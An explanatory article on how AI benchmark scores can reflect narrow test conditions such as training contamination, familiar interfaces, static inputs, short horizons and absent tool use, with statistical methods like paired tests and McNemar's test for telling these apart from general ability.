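# Narrow explanations of AI benchmark performance: familiar interfaces, training overlap, static inputs, short horizons and the absence of tool use

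## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

A benchmark, like a standardized test in school, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the results have also influenced the direction of AI research. In 1987 poor results on a speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, a US defence research agency, helped bring on a long slump in interest and funding. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and set off the boom in deep learning, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

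Companies now announce new models with tables of benchmark scores. A score of 90% may mean that the model has an ability it will carry into other settings. The score may also depend on something about the test. For example, the model may have trained on similar questions, or it may never have had to look anything up.

### How answers and actions become a score

A model here is a trained neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. Its input is called the prompt. The simplest benchmarks put one question in each prompt, collect one reply and compare it with an answer key. In GSM8K, for example, a set of grade-school math word problems, a program checks whether the model's final answer matches the reference answer, and the score is the percentage of matches.

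Other benchmarks score actions. An agent is a model that works over many steps: it calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result and chooses what to do next. The software around the model, called the harness (or scaffold in some papers), sets its prompts, tools, memory and permitted actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the grader, the program that awards the point, checks the test environment's database for a reservation. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, the grader runs the project's test suite. A repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others.

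An agent's output varies from run to run, so evaluators often allow several attempts, and the score depends heavily on how they combine the results. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 98% chance of at least one success in three and a 42% chance of three successes in three. Either figure can be reported as the score. A new harness can also change the score while the model stays the same because, as Anthropic stresses, the agent is a model and a harness working together.

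### From a score to an ability

A score of 90% on a test records a model's past performance, and concluding from it that the model can solve such problems is a prediction, mostly about cases nobody has tried. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities, treating a good score on a mathematics benchmark as a general ability to reason mathematically. According to *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), robotics researchers likewise use an average over a fixed set of test cases as evidence about a much broader range of situations.

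Inferring an ability from a benchmark score assumes that the model's success did not depend on incidental features of the test. If that assumption is correct, the score reflects a general ability, meaning that the model would still succeed if those features changed and the difficulty stayed the same. If not, the score has a narrow explanation, meaning that it is high because of some feature of the test setting and would fall if that feature changed. Which features count as incidental depends on the ability in question. For example, the lack of a calculator is incidental to a claim about mathematical reasoning but central to a claim about mental arithmetic.

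Asking more questions of the same kind cannot show which explanation of a benchmark score is right. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose we call an emerald "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and first examined later. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, and the two descriptions differ only for emeralds first examined after that date. Benchmarks raise a less contrived version of this problem. A high score on a legal test that supplies the relevant texts fits "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions when the test supplies the texts" and "recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. Only a different kind of task can distinguish between them, such as a research request where the model must find the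 current law itself.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because a different sample of questions might have been harder or easier. That margin covers only similar questions, so it does not account for a switch to another interface or the need to use a search tool. To measure those effects, evaluators have to change the condition and test again, ideally in a paired test, which gives the same model matched items that differ only in that condition.

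### Five test conditions

A test condition is something a benchmark holds fixed, such as its interface or the number of steps required. Five conditions are common candidates for narrow explanations of benchmark performance: familiar interfaces, training overlap, static inputs, short horizons and the absence of tool use.

- Familiar interface: the task reaches the model, and the model responds, in a form it knows well. A web agent may receive a page as structured text or as a screenshot, and skill with structured text need not carry over to screenshots.
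- Training overlap: the training data contain test items, their answers or close equivalents. Papers often call this contamination. A model that met a GSM8K problem in training may reproduce the answer without working it out.
- Static input: the material is complete at the start and does not change in response to what the model does. A reading-comprehension test hands over the passage with the question, whereas a customer-service agent may learn the next fact only by asking for it.
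- Short horizon: the task needs few steps. An exam question takes one reply. An agent that works through a long inspection procedure can make an early mistake that spoils everything after it.
- Absence of tool use: the model never has to choose a tool, call it or interpret what comes back. A closed-book law exam offers no occasion to search a case database badly.

Comparisons between existing tests often change more than one of these conditions. HotpotQA, a set of questions that require a model to combine facts from several passages, has two versions with the same questions. One supplies the relevant paragraphs mixed with distracting ones, and the other supplies only an index of Wikipedia to search. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) points out that the search version also requires the model to retrieve passages, ground its answer in what it finds, and complete a longer task.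 A lower score on the search version would not alone identify the cause. The effect of one condition can also depend on the level of another, which statisticians call an interaction.

### Depressed scores and mixed scores

The test setting can lower a score as well as raise it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the same model was run twice on the same mathematics benchmark, with identical prompts and scoring. It scored 0.08% when replies were limited to eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.18% when the limit was 1,024. The shorter limit had cut off almost every reply before the answer.

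A benchmark score can also depend on skills the benchmark isn't meant to test, which is easy to overlook. Many benchmarks require replies in JSON, a strict data format. Bean, Hafner and colleagues warn in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* that a model that is bad at producing JSON could therefore look incapable of a wide range of other tasks. Similarly, a model can reason correctly through a word problem in GSM8K and then make an arithmetic mistake. The benchmark's creators knew this and gave their own model a calculator. Evaluators who leave out the calculator are running a somewhat different test.

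A narrow explanation may account for only part of a score. Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark and 80% on new, equally difficult questions that it cannot have seen in training. Training overlap then explains about ten points. It does not explain the other eighty, though the model might lose some of those with a different interface or a longer task.

Scores across many benchmarks also seem to reflect a mixture of general and narrower abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, so models that rank high on one tend to rank high on the others. The correlation was nearly as strong between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as within a category (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* breaks a larger set of scores into statistical components. One broad component accounts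 for about half the variance. A much smaller one, of borderline significance, separates models that do well on agent tasks from models that do well on vision and advanced mathematics, and Claude models cluster at the agent end.

Correlations between benchmark scores are decent evidence that the scores reflect something general, but this evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. As Epoch AI acknowledges, the same pattern would appear if developers were working separately on every ability that customers want. Scores could also correlate partly because the benchmarks share a familiar interface or a static format.

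### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the problem of indirect measurement long before AI researchers did, because nobody can measure intelligence or extroversion directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score provides evidence about what the test is meant to measure. Speed at sudoku, for example, has poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence.

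A test can mismeasure an ability by leaving out relevant parts of it or by also measuring unrelated abilities, a distinction that Freiesleben (2026) takes from psychology in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Static inputs and short horizons usually cause the first problem, since they don't test gathering information or keeping a long task on course. A strict output format causes the second, since the score also depends on following the format. When the test overlaps with training data, it may measure memory of the answers instead of the skill.

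*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much attention benchmark designers pay to these issues. The study started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed them to 2,189, and a language model then screened these down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For every article, they recorded what the benchmark claimed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored them and how the authors justified their conclusions.

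Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of them had little help in telling real differences between models from chance. The paper reports that 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources, but elsewhere it gives 38.2% for earlier benchmarks and human exams together, which contradicts the 42.6%. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are uncertain because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the sample may miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

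Reusing an old test matters because its design reflects choices made for other reasons. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that suit hand calculation. Bean and colleagues argue that a model's AIME score would therefore not predict its performance on larger numbers, with which language models struggle. They offer this as an illustration and report no experiment on it. The difficulty might disappear for a model that can run code, so the example depends on tool use as well as on the numbers.

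How serious a benchmark's limitation is depends on what someone wants to claim from the score. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) build a framework for judging validity around this point in *Measurement to Meaning*. They separate claims about something an evaluator can measure directly (a criterion), such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook, from claims about something that has to be inferred (a construct), such as mathematical reasoning.

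Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person concludes that it can also answer the questions in a linear algebra textbook, another that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. The textbook claim is easy to check, either by giving the system the textbook questions or by showing that Olympiad scores predict textbook scores. Salaudeen and colleagues find this claim plausible from the start, perhaps too readily, since Olympiad problems do not require a course in linear algebra. The claim about expert reasoning needs far more evidence. Its defender has to show that the test covers the components of reasoning, that its scores agree with other measures of reasoning, and that they do not merely reflect something else, such as memorization. In general, a claim needs more evidence the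 further it goes beyond what the test measures.

A benchmark score can still be informative when it has a narrow explanation. GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Someone might cite a high GPQA score to show that a system can answer multiple-choice questions of this sort, that it can answer specialized scientific questions in general, or that its reasoning ability extends beyond current human specialties. Evidence that the score depends on the multiple-choice format would weaken the second and third claims but not the first.

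### Scoring errors

A faulty answer key also distorts scores, but in a different way. Someone who offers a narrow explanation accepts that the model succeeded on the test and disputes how far that success extends. With a scoring error, the record of success and failure is wrong, so, as Reynolds notes, the inference fails before anyone tries to extend it to new cases. The error is a flaw in the test and isn't evidence about the model. The remedy is to repair the task or the key.

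Mistakes in a benchmark's questions and answers can distort its scores considerably. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check its questions and answers, with models as a cross-check. They accepted 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the original question or answer was wrong.

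Correcting a benchmark can also lower scores. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) evaluates 16 agents that turn plain-language questions into database queries. After the researchers corrected a subset of one benchmark, relative changes in the agents' scores ranged from a 7% fall to a 31% rise, and the agents' ranking changed.

Benchmarks that score actions also have grading errors. On Terminal-Bench, which sets technical tasks at a command line, an audit found that an agent could fail because the instructions asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader checked only one location. In a flight-booking task from another benchmark, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the grader counted it as a failure. Anthropic advises that when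 a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the most likely cause is a flaw in the task.

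## How to tell the explanations apart by experiment

General ability and the five narrow explanations predict different results when the test changes. If a model scores 90% because it knows the interface well, its score should fall when the same questions appear in an unfamiliar interface and stay about the same when new questions appear in the old one. If it scores 90% because it trained on the questions, the opposite should happen.

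### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation of the high score | Change to the test | Predicted result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar interface | Same questions, new layout or answer format | Score falls, then recovers with practice in the new interface |
| Training overlap | New questions of equal difficulty, written after the training data ends | Score falls below the score on the old questions |
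| Static input | Same facts, released in stages or only on request | Score falls even though the model can obtain every fact |
| Short horizon | Same kinds of step, more of them in a row | Score falls faster than the error rate per step would suggest |
| Absence of tool use | Same questions, but part of the answer must come from a tool | Score falls, with errors in choosing the tool, calling it or reading the result |

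If general ability explains the scores, they should stay roughly the same after each of these changes, provided that the new version is no harder. On longer tasks, though, scores should fall even if the model handles each step equally well, because small errors add up. A model that gets 99% of steps right and cannot correct its mistakes will finish about 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Only a steeper fall than this would suggest that the length itself causes trouble.

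A change can also raise a score, as adding a calculator may, so the experiment should count gains as well as losses.

### The paired test

A paired test is easier to run on a model than on a person because a model keeps no memory of the first version of an item when it attempts the second, unless the harness stores one.

1. Choose the condition to change, and decide in advance how large a drop would matter.
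2. Make a changed version of every item. For training overlap this is impossible, since the same model cannot have both seen and not seen a question, so pair each old question with a new one on the same topic and of the same difficulty.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the model version, the harness, the limits on time and tokens, and the grader.
4. Run the two versions in shuffled order over the same period, so that server trouble or a silent update affects both.
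5. Sort the pairs by whether the model solved both versions, only the original, only the changed one, or neither.
6. Calculate the drop and its standard error, which measures how much the drop would typically vary with a different sample of items.

Here is an invented example with 500 matched items.

| | Solved in changed form | Failed in changed form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved in original form | 340 | 60 |
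| Failed in original form | 30 | 70 |

The model solves 400 items in the original form (80%) and 370 in the changed form (74%), a drop of 6 percentage points. Only the 90 items with different outcomes contribute to it. Call the number solved only in the original form b (60), the number solved only in the changed form c (30), and the total n (500). Each item contributes a difference of +1, −1 or 0, so the average difference is (b − c)/n and the average squared difference is (b + c)/n. Subtracting the square of the average from the average square gives the variance. Dividing that by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

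√((b + c) − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(90 − 1.8) / 500 ≈ 0.019

The standard error is about 1.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 2.3 to 9.7 points. The drop is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

If we ignored the pairing and treated 80% and 74% as scores on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points. Pairing reduces the standard error because questions that are hard in one form tend to be hard in the other, and subtracting the scores cancels out this shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the method for comparing two models on the same questions and calls the gain in precision "free". The same arithmetic applies to one model under two conditions.

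Researchers often report McNemar's test, which also uses only the items with different outcomes. Its statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), or 9.3 in the example, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the test to compare two ways of scoring the same model on the same items.

A large drop in score can be weak evidence if it comes from few items. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), two models differed by 14.3 points on German questions with incomplete context, but McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.39, so chance could easily have produced the gap. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tests models on medical exam questions, warns that even a statistically significant result can depend on a handful of questions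 when few outcomes differ.

The standard error is also too small if the items are related. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error on DROP about three times as large (1.34 instead of 0.44). An evaluator who generates ten items from each template faces the same problem.

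Testing many conditions also raises the risk of false positives. Five conditions and four models make 20 comparisons, so at the 5% level about one should look significant by chance even if no condition has an effect. The rheumatology study used Holm's correction for its ten comparisons on one benchmark and its five on another. This method compares the smallest p-value with the strictest threshold.

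### Two conditions at once

Changing one condition at a time can give the wrong answer even when every comparison is precise. The scores below are again invented.

| | Familiar interface | Unfamiliar interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items seen in training | 90 | 80 |
| Unseen items | 84 | 60 |

The model scores 90 on seen items in a familiar interface. Unseen items alone lower the score by 6 points, and an unfamiliar interface alone lowers it by 10. Together they lower it by 30, to 60. Someone who had made only the two separate comparisons and added the drops would have forecast 74. The 14-point difference between that forecast and the actual score is the interaction: the unfamiliar interface lowers the score by 10 points on seen items but by 24 on unseen ones.

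Memory may hide a model's weakness with the interface. A model that recognizes a question from a few words can recall the answer without reading the screen properly, but on a new question it has to read the screen. Interactions can also make the joint drop smaller than the sum of the separate drops. For example, if both changes make the model fail the same items, the joint score might be 80, a drop of 10.

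With an interaction this large, how much of the 30-point drop is due to the interface depends on the order in which the conditions are changed. It is 10 points if the interface changes first and 24 if it changes last. Assigning each condition a share of the total therefore means implicitly choosing an order or averaging over orders.

Interactions are also harder to measure than single drops. Suppose each row of the table uses 500 items and each interface drop has a standard error of 1.9 points, as in the earlier example. The interaction is the difference between the two drops, so its standard error is √(1.9² + 1.9²), or 2.7 points. An interaction of 14 points would be easy to distinguish from noise, but one of 5 points would not. Crossing all five conditions would take 32 versions of the test, so in practice evaluators have to pick the pairs for which they can name a plausible mechanism.

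### Ceilings, floors and the choice of scale

Part of an apparent interaction may come from the percentage scale. A model that scores 98% gets few questions only barely right, and a model at the guessing rate can hardly score lower. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, a model that scores 35% can drop only about 10 points to the guessing rate, so two changes that each lower its score by 8 points cannot together lower it by 16.

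The Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI uses to combine results from many benchmarks, handles this with an S-shaped curve. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α has the expected score

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and the curve flattens towards 0% and 100%. The slope determines how sharply scores change in between. Two benchmarks on the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A drop in capability from 150 to 140 lowers the expected score by 20 points on WeirdML (from 59% to 39%) and by 47 points on ARC-AGI (from 72% to 25%).

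On a logistic curve relating capability to success rate, equal losses of capability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Halving the odds takes a model from 98% to about 96%, or from 60% to about 43%, so a model can look robust merely because its score started near 100%.

On this scale, the interaction in the two-by-two example shrinks from 14 points to 10. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Unseen items alone reduce the odds to 5.25 to 1, and the unfamiliar interface alone reduces them to 4 to 1, so the changes multiply the odds by 0.58 and 0.44. If the changes did not interact, the odds with both would be about 2.33 to 1, or 70%. The model scores 60%, which is 10 points lower, and the other 4 points of the original interaction came from the shape of the curve.

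Neither the percentage scale nor the odds scale is the true one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in capability, or the reverse. The intervals on Epoch AI's index also depend on modelling assumptions. An interaction that appears on both scales deserves more confidence than one that appears on only one.

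### Other reasons for a drop

A drop that survives these checks still has several possible causes besides the narrow explanation under test.

A model may score lower on the changed version because that version is harder. Evaluators can check this by giving both versions to people with the relevant skills. If the model loses 12 points and people lose 11, difficulty accounts for nearly all of the drop. Because people remember questions, different people should take each version, or half should start with each. If people score near 100% on both versions, their scores won't show a difference in difficulty, although the time they take might. Versions that are equally hard for people may also not be equally hard for models. For example, most people would rather read a web page than the code behind it, but the code may not be harder for a model. To test for training overlap, evaluators can also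 use models whose training ended before the benchmark existed. If those models also do worse on the new questions, the new questions are probably harder.

The change may also have removed information. A screenshot can cut off a line of text, and a question split into several messages can lose a qualification. An equal-information version tests for this by putting everything the changed version contained back into a single prompt, as some studies of conversation do. If the score recovers, the model had enough information, and the way it was presented lowered the score.

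When a model has to search for information, the evaluator needs to distinguish what it could have found from what it did find. Suppose a model scores 90% when the test supplies the relevant passages and 70% when it has to search for them. The evaluator then gives the model the passages its search found, all in one prompt. A score of 72% would mean that the search missed something important. A score of 88% would mean that the model found what it needed but failed to use it during the longer task. If the collection being searched never contained the necessary passage, the test is at fault.

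A third possibility is that the changed version requires an additional skill. A model may understand contract law and still fail a legal test on screen because it clicks in the wrong place. Practice can separate the two skills if it uses unrelated material. If practice on shopping sites restores the score on the legal questions, the model already had the legal ability and lacked the skill with screens. Which score to report depends on the claim, since the score after practice is a better measure of legal reasoning and the score before practice is a better measure of how the model would cope in an office with unfamiliar software.

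Even a few examples in the prompt may count as practice. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with HELM, a large public collection of benchmark results. HELM's prompts included worked examples, while the paper's did not. On ten benchmarks, the two sets of model rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, where the model had to write an answer that exactly matched a label, the average was only 0.25. Desai and colleagues think the difference in prompts is the likely reason. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so these averages are rough.

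Finally, the drop may be rerun noise, which is the change in score when the same model is run again on the same tasks with the same harness. The 30 items that the model solved only in the changed form point to this possibility, because it may solve some of them about half the time in any form. The standard error already accounts for this item-by-item variation, but not for a problem that affects a whole run, such as a faulty server. Running the original version twice and comparing the results shows how large a "drop" appears when nothing has changed.

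More runs also make the estimate more precise, up to a point. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, the variance of the score falls by a third with two answers per question instead of one, by half with four, and never by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a version of the science benchmark GPQA, and eight times on a set of hard mathematics problems. Miller advises against reducing variance by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Doing so changes the model's behavior, and in one of his true-or-false examples it triples the smallest variance an evaluator could achieve.

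### When the score does not drop

A score that stays stable after a test is changed is good evidence of general ability only if the change was large enough to lower the score of a model that depends on the original condition. Rewording a question is a weak test for training overlap, because a model that memorized the solution may still recognize the problem, and moving a button is a weak test of dependence on an interface. Evaluators can check whether a change is large enough by trying it on a model they know depends on the condition, such as one they deliberately trained on the test items. If that model's score does not fall either, the experiment could not have detected the problem.

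The test may also be too small to detect a drop that matters. Suppose the model succeeds on 50 of 500 items only in their original form and on 40 only in their changed form. The drop is 2 points and not significant, but the confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 5.7. Someone who had decided beforehand that a 5-point drop would matter could not rule it out. If about 18% of items have different outcomes in the two forms, as in both examples, a test needs roughly 1,600 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 3 points.

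### Why agreement among benchmarks is not enough

Correlations among benchmarks can't replace these experiments. The correlations would be a strange coincidence if each score had its own narrow explanation, but a condition shared by the benchmarks can also produce them. If 20 tests all put one complete question in a prompt and ask for a short answer, a model that is unusually good with that format will do well on all 20.

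Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI notes that one benchmark in its correlation analysis covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations. Comparing models released within a few months of each other is a stricter test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the agreement but was not designed to explain it. The index builds on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a single scale even when no model has taken every test. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and for known errors in the answer keys, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart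 (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

A single number can hide differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). The index also takes each model's highest score across settings such as the amount of thinking. That is sensible for estimating a model's best performance, but it discards the variation between settings needed to test narrow explanations.

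### Traits and methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every psychological test as a "trait-method unit", because the score reflects both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method of measuring it. A high correlation between two tests may therefore come from a shared trait or a shared method. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations.

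One of their examples tests knowledge of mechanical facts and of electrical facts, each once with verbal questions and once with pictorial ones. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each test's results are.

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
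| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements. Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially, and here they do (0.61 and 0.51). These correlations should exceed those between tests that share neither trait nor method (0.49 and 0.45), which they do, though only just for electrical facts. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but those are higher, at 0.63 and 0.64. Two picture tests of different traits therefore agree more closely than two electricity tests that use different methods. Finally, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, but this check is informative only with at least three traits.

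Even the tests that share neither subject nor question type correlate at almost 0.5. This could reflect a general technical ability. Campbell and Fiske point out that it could equally reflect features common to all four tests, such as multiple-choice questions, machine-read answer sheets and people's skill at taking tests. They conclude that nobody can interpret the general factor without more varied methods and more independent traits. A general factor in AI benchmarks can't be interpreted either if all the benchmarks supply complete inputs and require no tools.

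Desai and colleagues adapted this design to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, they examined what best predicts whether two benchmarks rank models alike. A shared score format (multiple choice, exact match, or free responses graded by another model) had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for a shared concept. For example, one multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-response tests of refusal.

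This is fairly direct evidence that the test method affects which models perform best. But the existing benchmarks used in the study don't measure every concept in every format, so two tests with the same format may be alike in other ways too. The study also left out multi-turn tasks, so it doesn't show whether longer tasks or revealing information in stages would have a similar effect.

The paired test can detect an effect that is the same for every model, but correlations cannot. If an unfamiliar interface lowered every model's score by exactly 20 points, the ranking would not change, and scores on the two interfaces would correlate perfectly. A multitrait-multimethod study can therefore show that a condition favors some models over others, but showing that it inflates every model's score requires comparing score levels.

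### Model size and measurement error

Language models also differ from people in that their size strongly predicts their test scores. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so an apparent general ability may just reflect size. Kearns tried to separate the two with data from 4,395 models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of varied reasoning problems. The average correlation between task groups was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size could predict, so size explains only some of the correlation.

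Kearns started from the factor model that psychologists use, B = LF + E, where B contains the scores, F the unobserved abilities, L the weight of each ability in each task, and E the errors specific to each task. The error term can absorb a flaw in one task, such as confusing instructions, without distorting the estimate of the ability. When he fitted the factor model to the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and that factor rose with the size of the AI model.

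His alternative, the structured capabilities model, first converts the scores to undo the S-shaped curve, including the floor set by guessing. It then lets each ability depend on the logarithm of the AI model's size, n, which gives B′ = L[w log n] + E, where B′ is the converted scores and w is the effect of size on each ability. With these changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability was a stand-in for size.

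His own results suggest that most of the change comes instead from correcting for the curve. When he converted the scores but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as with size included. Including size improved the model on two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, but made the raw fit slightly worse.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict results on a task group left out of the analysis. He fitted each model to the lowest 80% of scores and used it to predict the highest 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method without an error term and 3.56 for size alone. It beat the earlier method on 12 of the 19 task groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

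The data are the main limitation for the five test conditions, because every task is multiple choice and the software selects the answer letter that the language model rates most probable. Any skill with this format therefore ends up in the estimated abilities, however carefully the statistical model accounts for size and error. Giving the same language models the same 19 task groups as open-ended questions would supply the second method that Campbell and Fiske's design requires.

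## How overlap with training data raises a score

A model trained on a benchmark's questions may remember the answers, but overlap can also raise its score without memory of any particular question. Training data can help in four ways, which differ in how far the gain extends.

- Exact recall: the training data contain the test item with its answer, and the model reproduces the answer. A coding model may gain like this by repeating a published bug fix.
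- Semantic duplicates: the training data contain a problem with the same content in different words or code. A model may have seen one Python function that flattens a nested list and then meet a test item that asks for another.
- Transfer within the benchmark: training on some of a benchmark's items improves the model's answers to the rest, which it has not seen in any form.
- Wider learning: the training material teaches a skill that also helps on other benchmarks.

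Exact recall is a narrow explanation for a higher score, while wider learning is what people usually mean by ability. Whether transfer within a benchmark counts as narrow is disputed. Students who practice on past exam papers do better on the next exam, partly because they have learned more of the subject and partly because they know what the examiners like to ask. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a gain "shallow generalization" when it extends to a benchmark's unseen items but not to related benchmarks. The model has done more than memorize, because it solves new problems. But if it has mainly learned the habits of one group of question writers, the gain will disappear when someone else writes the questions.

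The paper also acknowledges that developers may not need models that generalize far if they can bring every common task into the training data. A model trained on most kinds of office work could be useful even if it learned each kind separately. Its scores would still be poor evidence of how well it would do other kinds of work.

### Partial overlap

When only some items overlap, the benchmark score is a weighted average. If a share p of the items overlap and the model solves a fraction a of those and b of the rest, the score is

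S = pa + (1 − p)b

If 30% of a benchmark's items overlap with a model's training data, and the model answers 94% of those items and 74% of the rest correctly, its score is 0.3 × 94 + 0.7 × 74 = 80%.

The overlapping items may have been easier to begin with, which would explain part of the 20-point gap between the two groups. On CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates in the training data.

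The effect of overlap depends on a₀, the score the model would have had on the overlapping items without it. Overlap adds p(a − a₀) to the total score. If a₀ is 74%, the same as on the other items, overlap adds 6 points. If the overlapping items are easier and a₀ is 88%, it adds 1.8 points. If they are harder and a₀ is 64%, it adds 9 points.

Transfer within the benchmark also raises b. If training on the overlapping items raised the score on the rest from 68% to 74%, that would add another 4.2 points to the total. Deleting the overlapping items from the test would not remove this gain, so the score on the "clean" items would still be too high.

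### Adding test items on purpose

Researchers can estimate what a model would have scored without overlap by training two versions of it, one with the test items and one without. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, did this for machine translation, with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They first removed test items that already overlapped with the training data, then trained a clean version of each model on 325 billion tokens. To make the contaminated versions, they resumed training from copies of the clean models saved during training, replacing a small part of the data with test items. This kept each pair of models as similar as possible and avoided training every version from the beginning.

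The test items came from the 2023 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. The researchers scored translations with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely the wording matches a human translation. Adding each source sentence with its translation to the training data, in the format of the test, raised scores by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Adding only the source sentences or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects.

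Training on good translations could also have made the models better at translating in general. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues tested them on the 2024 round, which they had kept out of the training data. Gains on the 2023 items were up to 26 points larger than gains on the 2024 items, so most of the largest increases came from seeing those particular sentences.

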